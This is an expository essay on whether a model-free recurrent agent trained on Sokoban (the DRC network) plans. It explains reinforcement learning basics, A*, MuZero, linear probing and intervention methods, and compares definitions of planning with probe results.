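# Learned planning in model-free agents and the classical definitions of planning and search

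## Model-free training, model-based planning and the Sokoban agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives numerical rewards. Researchers divide the methods into model-based and model-free. A model-based method has a model of the environment, a way of predicting what an action will lead to, and can use it to plan by working out the consequences of actions before taking them. A model-free method has no such model and adjusts the agent's behaviour directly from what happened when the agent acted.

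In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used a model-free method to train a neural network to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Although it would be natural to expect planning only from model-based methods, the network behaved enough like a planner that other researchers began to look inside it for a plan. Whether what they found amounts to planning depends partly on which definition is used.

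### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical framework for these problems is the Markov decision process. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) defines it by four components, here written $(S, A, T, R)$. $S$ is the set of states; in Sokoban, a state is the layout of walls, targets and boxes together with the player's position. $A$ is the set of actions, which in Sokoban are the four directions of movement. The transition model $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ gives the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sokoban is deterministic, so $T$ puts all its probability on a single next state.

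A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state, it gives an action or a probability for each action. The agent's aim is a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually slightly below 1. Guez and colleagues set it to 0.97, so a reward fifty steps away counts about a fifth as much as an immediate one.

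*A Short Survey On Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines two functions that measure how good a state or an action is under a policy $\pi$. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. An agent that had the Q function of the best possible policy could act without looking ahead, by comparing the Q values of its four actions and taking the action with the largest.

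Q-learning is a model-free way to estimate those numbers. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and makes one correction:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bracketed term is the fresh estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next) minus the old one. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the fresh one. Suppose the old estimate for a push is 2, the push earns a reward of 1, and the best action in the new state has an estimated value of 3. With $\gamma = 0.97$ the fresh estimate is 3.91, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the stored estimate rises from 2 to about 2.19. The rule does not use $T$, so the agent learns what the push leads to by making it.

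Value iteration uses the model instead. For a state $s$ it computes

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\,\Big]$$

and repeats this over all the states until the values settle. This step (a "backup", because it carries value from later states back to earlier ones) considers every action and every possible next state, including actions that nobody has ever tried. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the procedure presupposes a complete model, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to estimate its values.

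The two rules are more similar than they look. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022), which follow the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, describe a planning method that applies the same Q-learning correction to transitions generated by a model. Only the source of $r$ and $s'$ changes. Hester and Stone likewise distinguish model-free methods, which update values directly from experience in the domain, from model-based methods, which update them from a model learned from such experience.

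This kind of planning is called background planning when it happens entirely during learning, to improve a stored policy or value function. The trained agent may still act by looking up a stored number. In decision-time planning, the agent plans when it has to act, and chooses its action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future actions. The dispute over the Sokoban agent concerns decision-time planning.

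### A\*, Monte Carlo tree search and MuZero

A\* searches for a shortest path from a starting state to a goal, using exact rules of the environment that the programmer supplies. It keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored. Each has a score $f = g + h$, where $g$ counts the steps taken so far and $h$, the heuristic, estimates the steps left. A\* repeatedly removes the state with the lowest score, uses the rules to generate every state one move away, and adds those to the list. If $h$ never overestimates, the first solution removed from the list is a shortest one. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used A\* to solve Sokoban levels. For $h$, they added up the distances from each box to its nearest target, counted in horizontal and vertical squares. This sum never overestimates the steps left, since one step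 can push at most one box by one square. Each level took between a few seconds and 15 minutes on one processor.

Monte Carlo tree search suits games with too many continuations to search exhaustively. It grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, concentrating on the promising ones. Each simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree, favoring actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. When a simulation leaves the existing tree, the algorithm adds the new position, estimates its value, and passes the estimate back up to every position on the path. After a fixed number of simulations, the program chooses a move based on how often the search visited each option at the root. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, searches this way using the true rules of the game, with a neural network that estimates values and suggests which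 moves to explore.

MuZero runs nearly the same search without being given the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions. A representation function turns past observations into a hidden state $s^0$. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$. A prediction function computes a policy and a value from each hidden state, and these guide the tree search, which used 800 simulations per search in board games. In training, the system unrolls its model along five actions it actually took and adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards match the observed ones, the predicted values match the returns that followed, and the predicted policy matches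 the policy the search produced. The hidden state only has to support good predictions of reward, value and policy, so it need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board. Even so, MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in Go, chess and shogi.

Unlike the Sokoban agent, MuZero has an explicit model. Its dynamics function is a separate component that the designers built in and that a planning procedure can query.

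### What the label "model-free" leaves open

"Model-free" describes how an agent is trained, so it does not determine whether the trained agent carries out the computation called decision-time planning. Two agents trained by the same Q-learning rule can differ in whether they plan.

An agent that keeps its Q values in a table acts by looking up the row for the current state and taking the largest entry. It computes no consequences, so it does no decision-time planning. Another agent might compute its Q values with a large recurrent network that runs through several rounds of internal processing before every action. The training rule pushes the network's weights towards better estimates but doesn't restrict how the network computes them. If some setting of the weights gives better estimates by tracing where the boxes would go after a series of pushes, training may arrive at it. Whether this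 happens has to be established for the particular network and can't be inferred from the name of the training algorithm.

An agent can also train with a model and search, then act competently without either. MuZero used both throughout its training, but it still played Atari games well when Schrittwieser and colleagues cut its search to a single simulation, so that it simply followed its policy network. They took this as a sign that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search during training. Training a network to output directly what a planner would have computed is called amortised planning, and it makes planning harder to infer from good play.

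Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition should deny that a deep network is effectively planning if it imitates a planning process almost perfectly. They chose to judge by behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the network's internal activity to find out whether the behaviour comes from planning or from another mechanism that merely resembles it. The word "explicit" is important when we say that such agents have no explicit world model, because Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the weights of a Sokoban network trained without a model encode the change of position that each move produces, which they describe as part of a learned transition model.

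### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

Sokoban is a grid puzzle in which the player wins by pushing every box onto a target. The player moves up, down, left or right, and moving into a box pushes it one square, provided the square beyond is free. The game is difficult because boxes cannot be pulled. A box in a corner can never be moved again, so unless the corner is a target, the level is lost, although the game may continue for another hundred moves. Even a push onto a target can be a mistake if it blocks the route another box needs.

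Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. No known method solves all such problems quickly. But this result concerns boards of any size, and A\* finds solutions on the small boards in these studies.

The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated by computer and released. Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes, four targets and walls around the edge, which leave a playable area of 8×8. The "unfiltered" set contains 900,000 levels for training and 100,000 for testing, straight from the generator. The "medium" set (450,000 and 50,000) contains only levels that a small trained network failed to solve in ten attempts. The 3,332 "hard" levels are ones that a stronger network failed to solve, again in ten attempts. "Hard" therefore means hard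 for earlier networks of the same family, and a hard level does not necessarily have a long solution or take a search algorithm much time.

The agent receives a reward of 10 for completing a level, 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, and −1 for pushing one off, along with a small penalty for every step. Episodes last at most 120 steps. Because there are so many layouts, and the test levels are kept separate from the training set, an agent cannot succeed by memorising which move goes with which picture.

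### The DRC agent

Guez and colleagues named their network the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one moment to the next and has learned gates that control what it keeps, adds and passes on. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory as a grid. In the DRC agent the grid matches the Sokoban board, with 32 numbers at every square, one for each "channel". Each layer updates the numbers at a square from those in the 3×3 block around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. This layout makes the network easier to study, because what it computes about a square tends to be stored at that square.

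At each time step a small convolutional encoder first turns the image of the board, $x_t$, into a grid of features $i_t$. A stack of ConvLSTM layers then processes these features from bottom to top. One pass through the stack is a tick. The network makes several ticks before it acts, and the output of the top layer feeds back into the bottom layer at the next one. The name DRC($D$,$N$) records the number of layers $D$ and the number of ticks $N$. For the most closely studied version, DRC(3,3), the memory after a time step is

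$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

where $f$ stands for one tick. Three layers run three times, which amounts to nine layers of sequential computation per action. Because $s_t$ carries over to the next time step, the network can also continue a computation from one move to the next. Finally, a layer of 256 units reads the whole grid and produces two outputs, a probability for each action and an estimate of the value of the current policy.

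The DRC agent also takes the maximum and the average of each channel over the whole board and feeds a learned combination of them to every square at the next tick. Without this shortcut, information about an obstacle on the far side of the board would spread slowly, because a 3×3 update carries information only to neighbouring squares. When Guez and colleagues removed the shortcut, the agent learned more slowly at first but eventually performed equally well.

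Its training method is actor-critic learning. The "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is the value estimate, and the policy's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\big(g_t - v_\theta(h_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of observations, $g_t$ an estimate of the return that followed, and $v_\theta(h_t)$ the critic's forecast of that return. The update makes the chosen action more likely if $g_t$ is above the forecast and less likely if it is below. Guez and colleagues used a distributed form of this method, IMPALA, in which 200 copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner, which corrects for the copies' slightly out-of-date weights. The training objective also encourages varied actions and penalizes large outputs and weights. No term in it compares a predicted next board with the real one, and nothing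 in the architecture resembles a search tree. The critic does predict the future in a sense, but only as a single number.

Each group trained its own copy of what the literature calls "the" DRC agent. The original DRC(3,3) of Guez and colleagues has 2,042,376 parameters and works from 80×80-pixel images. The often-quoted figure of about 1.3 million parameters is for the copy that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 for some 2 billion steps. They used images with one pixel per square and a step penalty of 0.1 instead of the original 0.01. Roughly 820,000 of that copy's parameters are in the layer that reads the final grid, so the recurrent core has fewer than half a million. Bush and colleagues trained their copy for 250 million steps on a symbolic encoding of the 8×8 playable area. A detailed finding about one copy is good evidence, but not quite proof, that the same is true of the others.

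Researchers suspected that Guez and colleagues' agent plans because it solved unfamiliar levels, learned from fairly few training levels and did better with extra time before its first move.

### Linear probes and interventions

Testing that suspicion requires interpreting the network's activations, and the standard tool for this is the linear probe. A researcher picks a feature, records the activations on many boards together with the feature's correct value, and trains a linear model to predict the value from the activations. For a feature with several classes, the probe computes a score $l_k = w_k \cdot g$ for each class $k$, where $g$ is the vector of activations and $w_k$ is a learned vector of weights, and predicts the class with the highest score.

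One feature Bush and colleagues chose is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square: up, down, left, right or never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers determined it from the rest of the episode. Their smallest probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer holds at that square and has only 160 weights, 32 for each of the five classes. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's cases that the probe finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, and averaged it over the classes. Plain accuracy would be misleading, since a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about most squares.

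There are two reasons to doubt a successful probe. The first is that the probe may have computed the answer itself from information about the board, rather than reading an answer the network had already computed. Small linear probes limit this risk, and comparing them with a baseline helps measure it. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation, and it did far worse than the probes trained on the network's activations.

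Such a comparison does not resolve the second doubt, which is that a network may contain information it does not use. Suppose that some channel marks the box nearest to the player. A probe could use that channel to predict fairly well which box the player will push next, even if no later layer uses the channel when the agent chooses a move. In that case, it would be a mistake to call this correlate of the agent's future behaviour a plan.

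To deal with this, researchers intervene: they change the activations so that the probe reads something else, let the network run on, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest edit that achieves the desired reading. If $h$ is the activation vector, $p$ the probe's weight vector for the chosen class and $\alpha$ the score they want, the edited vector is

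$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

If the score is already at least $\alpha$, the edit changes nothing. Otherwise, it moves $h$ along the probe's direction until the score equals $\alpha$. The causal effect, which measures success, is the fraction of cases in which the agent then acts as the probe's new reading implies.

Probing and intervention can give very different results. A probe for the next box the agent would push reached an F1 score of 74 out of 100, but edits based on it changed the agent's actions as intended in only about 5.5% of cases. One might have concluded from the probe alone that the agent represents its next box and uses that information to choose its actions.

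Interventions can also give misleading results. If $\alpha$ is too large, the edit disrupts the network and the agent moves at random, so the measure counts only changes in the predicted direction. A weak effect does not prove that the network ignores the feature. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box, target or player currently stood, and activations at other squares still carried the old information and may have counteracted the edit.

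## What the definitions of planning require

Probes and interventions can show that a network holds certain information and uses it to choose actions. Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. Definitions in classical AI require a model and a sequence of actions, while those in reinforcement learning require a model but not always a sequence. Researchers who study model-free agents have written definitions that don't require a separate model.

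### A corridor with two doors

A small example shows where the definitions differ. Six squares in a row are numbered 1 to 6, and squares 1 and 6 are doorways. The agent starts on square 3 and can move left or right. Reaching either doorway earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Sometimes the left door is locked, and moving left from square 2 then leaves the agent on square 2. The agent can see from the start whether the door is locked.

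With a discount factor of 0.9, an exit after $n$ moves is worth $0.9^{\,n-1}$. When the left door is open, going left takes two moves and is worth 0.9, while going right takes three and is worth 0.81. When the left door is locked, the agent should go right from the start, because going left first and turning back takes five moves and is worth only about 0.66.

Suppose that five agents all take the best route in both situations:

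- One follows a lookup table in which a programmer has written the right move for every state.
- One has learned a table of Q values by Q-learning.
- One is a Dyna agent, which combines Q-learning with a learned model.
- One runs A\* on the rules of the corridor.
- One is a recurrent network like the DRC agent, which sees the whole corridor, has learned by model-free training and runs several ticks before each move.

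Nobody could tell them apart from these walks alone.

### Deriving behaviour from a model

In classical AI, a planner receives a description of a problem and works out a solution. Geffner and Bonet, in *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning*, describe planning as the approach in which an agent's behaviour follows automatically from a model of its actions, sensors and goals. The lecture slides *Automated (AI) Planning* write out the simplest such model. It has a finite set of states $S$, an initial state $s_0$, a set $S_G$ of goal states, a set $A(s)$ of actions that are possible in state $s$, and a transition function $f(a,s)$ that gives the next state. A plan is then a sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ that leads from the initial state to a goal:

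$$s_{i+1} = f(a_i, s_i), \qquad a_i \in A(s_i), \qquad s_n \in S_G$$

In the corridor, a state consists of the agent's position and whether the left door is locked. The plan is (left, left) if the door is unlocked and (right, right, right) if it is locked. *Non-classical Planning with a Classical Planner* (Geffner, 2014) uses "classical planning" only for problems with deterministic actions and a fully known initial state. Sokoban meets both conditions.

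Bush and colleagues attribute this view of planning to Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, and the idea that planning is a search problem to Korf (1987). With a search algorithm such as A\*, an agent can reject one path and choose another before it moves. Suppose the left door is locked and the heuristic $h$ is the distance to the nearer door, ignoring locks. Square 2 gets the score $1+1=2$ and square 4 gets $1+2=3$, so A\* explores the left side first. From square 2 it finds nothing new, because the door is locked. It then explores square 4, continues through 5 to 6, and returns (right, right, right).

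Sutton and Barto's textbook defines planning more broadly, as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. A policy specifies how to act in every state, so the computation doesn't have to produce a route. Value iteration on the corridor is planning in this sense, although it only computes a value for each state.

The textbook also distinguishes searching through states, as A\* does, from searching through plans. A plan-space method starts with one plan and changes it into another, and some only partly specify the order of the steps. Sutton and Barto set plan-space methods aside because they are hard to apply efficiently to reinforcement learning problems, but unordered plans are relevant to the Sokoban agent.

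### Background planning and decision-time planning

Dyna is Sutton and Barto's standard example of an agent that plans without working out a route. After each real move, the simplest version, Dyna-Q, updates its value estimate for the state and action using Q-learning. It then records in its model the reward and next state that followed. Finally, it repeats the following $n$ times using simulated experience. It picks a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, looks up the result in the model, and applies the same update as it would after a real move.

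Suppose a Dyna agent starts with all its Q values at zero and a learning rate of 1. On its first episode it walks right from square 3 and reaches the exit. The walk changes only the value of moving right from square 5, which becomes 1. If the agent then simulates moving right from square 4 and then from square 3, those values become 0.9 and 0.81. A plain Q-learner would have to repeat the walk twice to get the same values. In the textbook's test, a maze with 47 states, an agent without simulated steps needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. An agent with 5 simulated steps per real step needed about five episodes, and one with 50 needed three.

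When the trained Dyna agent has to act, it compares entries in a table, just as the Q-learner does. All its planning is background planning. In decision-time planning, by contrast, the agent usually discards the computed values once it has chosen an action, since it may not see the same state again for a long time.

Decision-time planning can look just one step ahead. An agent might store values for states and use its model only to predict which square each action leads to. On square 3 with the left door open, it would predict squares 2 and 4, find that their values are 1 and 0.9, and go left. Sutton and Barto count this as decision-time planning, though they call it an almost degenerate case.

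Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, define planning as using a learned or given model to construct trajectories or plans, whether to choose actions or to learn. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Sokoban and 9×9 Go, and scored them on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead when it computed its learning targets, and never searched to choose a move, had a median score of 46.7%. Another version used the full tree search to compute its learning targets but still picked its moves straight from the policy network. It scored 68.5%, so much of its skill came from planning even though it did not plan when it acted.

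Bush and colleagues cite the same work for a narrower definition, in which an agent uses a world model to choose its current action. This is one reason to check which kind of planning a claim is about.

Neuroscientists mostly use "planning" to mean decision-time planning. Mattar and Lengyel (2022), as quoted by Bush and colleagues, define it as selecting an action or a sequence of actions "in terms of the desirability of their outcomes". This definition doesn't mention a model. It also doesn't specify how the brain works out desirability, which is a weakness.

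### Definitions for agents without an explicit model

Guez and colleagues judged their agent on whether it handles unfamiliar levels, learns from little data and improves with extra time, so they did not have to settle how it works internally. They expected a planner to handle unfamiliar levels because it can make a prediction about a new position by searching nearby positions. They expected it to learn from little data because the rules of a game like chess are easier to learn than the value of every position.

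These are reasonable things to expect of a planner, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for planning. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* describes how animal behaviour that looks planned can also come from model-free learning, repeating earlier choices or working memory. Agents that do plan may also generalize poorly. Hamrick and colleagues found that explicit planning helped MuZero with small changes in the environment if its model was good, but did not by itself produce strong generalization to new situations.

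Bush and colleagues put the mechanism back into the definition. They take plans to be sequences of potential future actions, and they say that an agent plans if it

1. forms plans,
2. evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
3. is influenced by them when it acts.

The second condition is the main change from the older definitions. It requires the agent to predict consequences but does not require an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues limit the definition to decision-time planning, which excludes background planning.

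Agents can be sorted by how explicit their world model and search procedure are, which shows how the DRC agent differs from earlier planners. These agents include MCTSNet, a network with the structure of a tree search; I2A, which runs a learned model forward and passes the imagined futures to its policy network; and Thinker, which learns how to use its learned model.

| Agent | World model | Search procedure |
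|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | explicit, known | explicit, handcrafted |
| MuZero | explicit, learned | explicit, handcrafted |
| MCTSNet | explicit, known | explicit, partly learned |
| I2A | explicit, learned | explicit, partly learned |
| Thinker | explicit, learned | explicit, fully learned |
| DRC | not explicit | not explicit |

Bush and colleagues list the DRC agent only as a "potential example" because nobody knew before their study whether it planned. They call a model explicit if it depends more on handcrafted than on learnable parts, and a search explicit if it relies on handcrafted elements. These definitions don't quite fit their table, which lists Thinker's search as explicit even though it is fully learned. In the table, a model or search seems to count as explicit if the designers gave the agent a separate component for it.

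Taufeeque and colleagues, in their 2024 study, thought that Guez and colleagues had not made precise what it means to say that the agent plans. They defined the plan and the search separately. A plan is simply the sequence of the agent's future actions. By that definition alone, anything that goes on acting has a plan, so the important term is a causally represented plan. Let $z_t$ be the network's internal state now, $s_k$ a possible later state of the environment and $a_k$ the action the agent takes there. The network causally represents its plan if a simple model $m$, such as a logistic regression, can read off the later actions with sufficient accuracy,

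$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{on average for } k > t,$$

and if the relation still holds after someone changes $z_t$. An edit that makes $m$ read "right" where it used to read "left" must lead the agent to go right.

They define search as a decision-making process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. The network must represent competing plans and choose between them, but it doesn't have to predict exact future boards, because the evaluation may rely on heuristics or on a partial model.

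### A plan without an order

Both groups define a plan as a sequence, but the DRC agent does not seem to contain one in the ordinary sense. Bush and colleagues tested whether their agent represents "my action in one step", "my action in two steps", and so on up to ten steps ahead. Their probes, which had 10,240 weights and read a whole layer of the network at once, did only a little better than probes on the raw board and much worse than the small probes for directions at single squares. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent plans by representing directions at individual squares rather than a list of moves.

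In the corridor, such a map would have an arrow pointing right on squares 3, 4 and 5, and one can recover the sequence by following the arrows. In Sokoban, however, the map may show paths for several boxes, and it is usually unclear which of them the agent will follow first. The formula of Taufeeque and colleagues allows for this because $m$ receives the later state $s_k$ as an input. The network therefore has to supply the action it will take in that state, but not when it will get there.

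In theories of planning in the brain, a plan is closer to a sequence. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* defines a plan as a proposed sequence of actions and states, and in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* a recurrent network represents each future moment separately. But an unordered map is hardly a reason to say that an agent has no plan, since classical AI has long accepted plans whose steps are only partly ordered. An agent with such a map still has to work out which part of the plan to carry out next as it acts.

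### The requirements side by side

The table sets out what each definition requires. Guez and colleagues have no row, because their criterion places no requirement on the mechanism.

| Definition | Model | Explicit model | Action sequence | Several candidates | Evaluation | Decision-time computation | Causal influence on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical AI | yes | yes | yes | when defined as search | yes, against the goal | usually | assumed |
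| Sutton and Barto | yes | yes, as an input | no | no | in practice, through values | no | through the policy |
| Hamrick and colleagues | yes | yes, given or learned | trajectories or plans | no | not stated | no | not stated |
| Mattar and Lengyel | not stated | no | a single action is enough | implied | yes | implied | yes |
| Bush and colleagues | any way of predicting consequences | no | yes | not clearly | yes | yes | yes |
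| Taufeeque and colleagues, causally represented plan | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, search | heuristics or a partial model are enough | no | yes, possibly partial | yes | yes | yes | yes, by selection |

The older definitions hardly mention causal influence because nobody needed to ask about it. If a programmer writes a planner and has the agent execute its output, the plan obviously influences the agent. With a trained network, researchers have to establish by experiment whether a plan influences the agent.

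Without an explicit model, an agent's mistakes are harder to diagnose. A researcher can give MuZero's dynamics function any hidden state and any action, including one that the agent would never take, and compare the predicted reward with the real one. If the agent makes a bad move, the researcher may be able to tell whether its predictions were wrong or its search was too shallow. The features that Bush and colleagues read from the DRC agent instead predict which way the agent will push a box, given how it behaves. A transition model is more general, because it also predicts what would happen if the agent pushed the box some other way. An agent could be good at predicting its own pushes but poor at predicting the results of pushes it wouldn't make.

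The definition of a causally represented plan also doesn't require evaluation, so meeting it doesn't show how the plan was produced. The definition of search does require evaluation, but it allows heuristics, which makes search harder to test for. A\* is a known algorithm that researchers can look for inside a network, whereas a learned heuristic could take almost any form. If a probe finds no value attached to each plan, the network may not be searching, or it may be scoring its plans in a way that the probe can't detect.

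The requirement for several candidates is also hard to apply to planners that evaluate options in parallel, since it suggests considering one option after another, as A\* does. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* contrasts such sequential search with a recurrent network that evaluates many possible futures in parallel while settling into a good sequence of actions. Whether this network "generates several plans" depends on how distinct the alternatives must be to count as separate.

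### Classifying the five agents

The A\* agent meets every definition of planning and search in the table. It has the rules, compares paths before it moves, and then follows the one it chose. If someone altered the stored route, it would follow the altered route.

The lookup table meets none of these definitions. It maps each state to a move and does not represent what happens next. If the programmer had filled it in by running value iteration, Sutton and Barto would count that computation as planning, but the agent that reads the table would still not be planning.

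The definitions differ on whether Dyna is a planner because they differ on when planning can happen. Sutton and Barto count it as one, as do Hamrick and colleagues. Under Bush and colleagues' definition it is not a planner, because it only compares stored numbers at decision time. It also fails the formal definition of classical AI, because it never looks for a sequence of actions from the starting square to a door.

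The Q-learner has no model, so it does not plan under the definitions used in classical AI, by Sutton and Barto, or by Hamrick and colleagues. But it arguably does under Mattar and Lengyel's wording, because it goes left on the basis that 0.9 is more than 0.81, and those two numbers estimate how desirable the outcomes are. Mattar and Lengyel presumably did not mean to include it, since neuroscience normally contrasts planning with model-free learning. To exclude it, their definition would also have to specify how the agent arrives at the numbers.

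The recurrent network could work in several ways. Here are three networks that would all walk the corridor perfectly:

- A *reflex* network detects the lock and outputs "right".
- A *recall* network detects the lock, copies a memorised route into its memory as arrows on squares 3, 4 and 5, and then follows the arrows.
- A *revising* network first draws arrows to the left. When these meet the locked door it removes them, and it draws new ones from the right-hand door back to the agent.

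None of the three networks has an explicit model, so all three fail the older definitions. The reflex network also fails the newer ones. The recall network has a causally represented plan, since a probe could read the arrows and changing them would change the walk, but it does not evaluate anything. The revising network seems to meet all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions. It also searches if it chose the right-hand route by comparing it with the left-hand one, but not if it only repaired a single plan until it worked. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their DRC agent does not search.

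### Whether the newer definitions admit too much

A causally represented plan is not enough for planning, and the recall network seems to be a good example. A driver who follows written directions has a plan and acts on it, but someone else may have done the planning. Taufeeque and colleagues do not offer a causally represented plan as a complete definition of planning, which is why a separate definition of search is useful.

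The Q-learner is also a problem for the definition from Bush and colleagues. Suppose we call "left" and "right" plans of one step each. The Q values predict their consequences, at least in the sense of total reward, and the agent takes the action with the larger value. If the definition allows any method of prediction, the Q-learner has formed plans, evaluated them and let them influence its action, and almost every value-based agent is a planner.

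I think the definition survives this, but only if we read it more strictly than its wording requires. A plan has to extend over several actions, and the predicted consequences have to include something that happens along the way, not just a number for how well things will turn out. Bush and colleagues clearly intend something like this, since they speak of sequences and look for features that represent future moves and their effects on the boxes. The Q-learner then doesn't count as planning, because it produces its 0.9 without predicting a route.

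Whether the agent plans now depends mostly on evaluation, which is also the hardest condition to verify. Bush and colleagues count avoiding or improving bad plans as evidence of evaluation. Yet the revising network might remove its arrows by a local rule, such as "delete any arrow that points at a lock". This could count as prediction, because the rule captures a consequence, that a locked door blocks the agent, and A\* uses the same fact when it applies $f$. But A\* could apply $f$ to any arrangement of doors and walls, whereas the local rule covers a single situation. Prediction is therefore a matter of degree. A researcher could get some idea of how much of the environment the network can predict by adding obstacles it has never met, or by editing only its representation of the lock and checking whether the arrows to the left disappear.

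The older definitions also count some simple computations as planning, because requiring an explicit model doesn't guarantee long or careful deliberation. The agent that predicts one step ahead and compares two stored values is planning by Sutton and Barto's definition, though it does less computation than the revising network. Hamrick and colleagues found that planning just two steps ahead during training was surprisingly effective, even in Go.

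However, this definition decides in advance whether model-free agents can plan. *The Model-based Approach to Autonomous Behavior* (Geffner, 2010) distinguishes between controllers written by a programmer, learned from experience, and derived from a model by a planner. This is a sensible way to classify methods of building agents, and the definition causes no problems there. But if planning requires an explicit model, then model-free agents, which by definition have none, cannot plan, and no experiment on the DRC agent could show otherwise.

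Requiring a separate model also has odd results. If a recurrent network were trained to reproduce every internal step of MuZero's search, including each predicted state and each comparison, it would perform the same computation without a separate model component. Under the strict definition, the network would not be planning, even though MuZero is.

Guez and colleagues gave the example of a network that emulates a planner almost perfectly, but they did not distinguish between copying the planner's steps and copying only its moves. Bush and colleagues' three conditions do. A network that copies the steps forms and evaluates plans, but one that has learned only to output the same moves may form no plans, and then it fails the definition however well it plays. A definition can therefore drop the requirement for an explicit model without counting every good imitation of a planner as a planner.

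## How a plan is represented inside the agent

If the DRC agent plans, its activations should hold information about its own future moves. What happens to a square in Sokoban depends mostly on the squares next to it, and the agent's memory is a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for this information in features of single squares, each stored at the matching position in the grid.

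### Two arrows for every square

Each square has a pair of features. The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, and the agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next enter it. Both features have the same five classes, including "never".

Suppose five squares are in a row, with the agent on square 1, a box on square 3 and a target on square 5. The agent walks right to square 2, then pushes the box from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5. At the start, squares 2, 3 and 4 have a rightward arrow for the agent, and squares 3 and 4 have one for the box. All other labels are "never". Once the agent has stepped onto square 2, its agent label changes to "never" because the agent won't enter that square again.

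The features describe the agent by how it enters a square and a box by how it leaves one. These match during a push, because the agent steps onto the square that the box is leaving and both move in the same direction. Bush and colleagues also tested the reverse, using the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction in which a box enters one. Single-square probes did moderately worse on the reversed agent feature and slightly worse on the reversed box feature. Dropping the directions, so that the probe only had to predict whether the agent would enter a square or push a box off it, made the task only a little easier. The network therefore seems to store directions and not just which squares it will use.

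Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each of the agent's three layers, using activations from the last tick before each action. They trained the probes on data from 3,000 episodes and tested them on data from 1,000 episodes on other levels. Besides the single-square probe, they trained one that takes a 3×3 block of squares and has 1,440 weights. The baseline probes used the same window sizes but took the raw board as input, with seven numbers describing each square's contents.

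Averaging the F1 scores that they report for the five classes gives these results, out of 100:

| Feature and probe size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one square | 80.2 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 22.6 |
| Agent approach, 3×3 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 46.2 |
| Box push, one square | 86.8 | 93.5 | 87.4 | 25.4 |
| Box push, 3×3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 52.3 |

The single-square baseline is a weak comparison. Its input shows whether a square holds a box but not where the walls and targets are, and it almost always predicts "never". Its F1 score for up, down and left is zero. The 3×3 baseline is a better test, and the probes on the network's activations still score about 40 points higher. The probes gain little from the larger window, which suggests that the network stores most of what it has computed about a square at that square.

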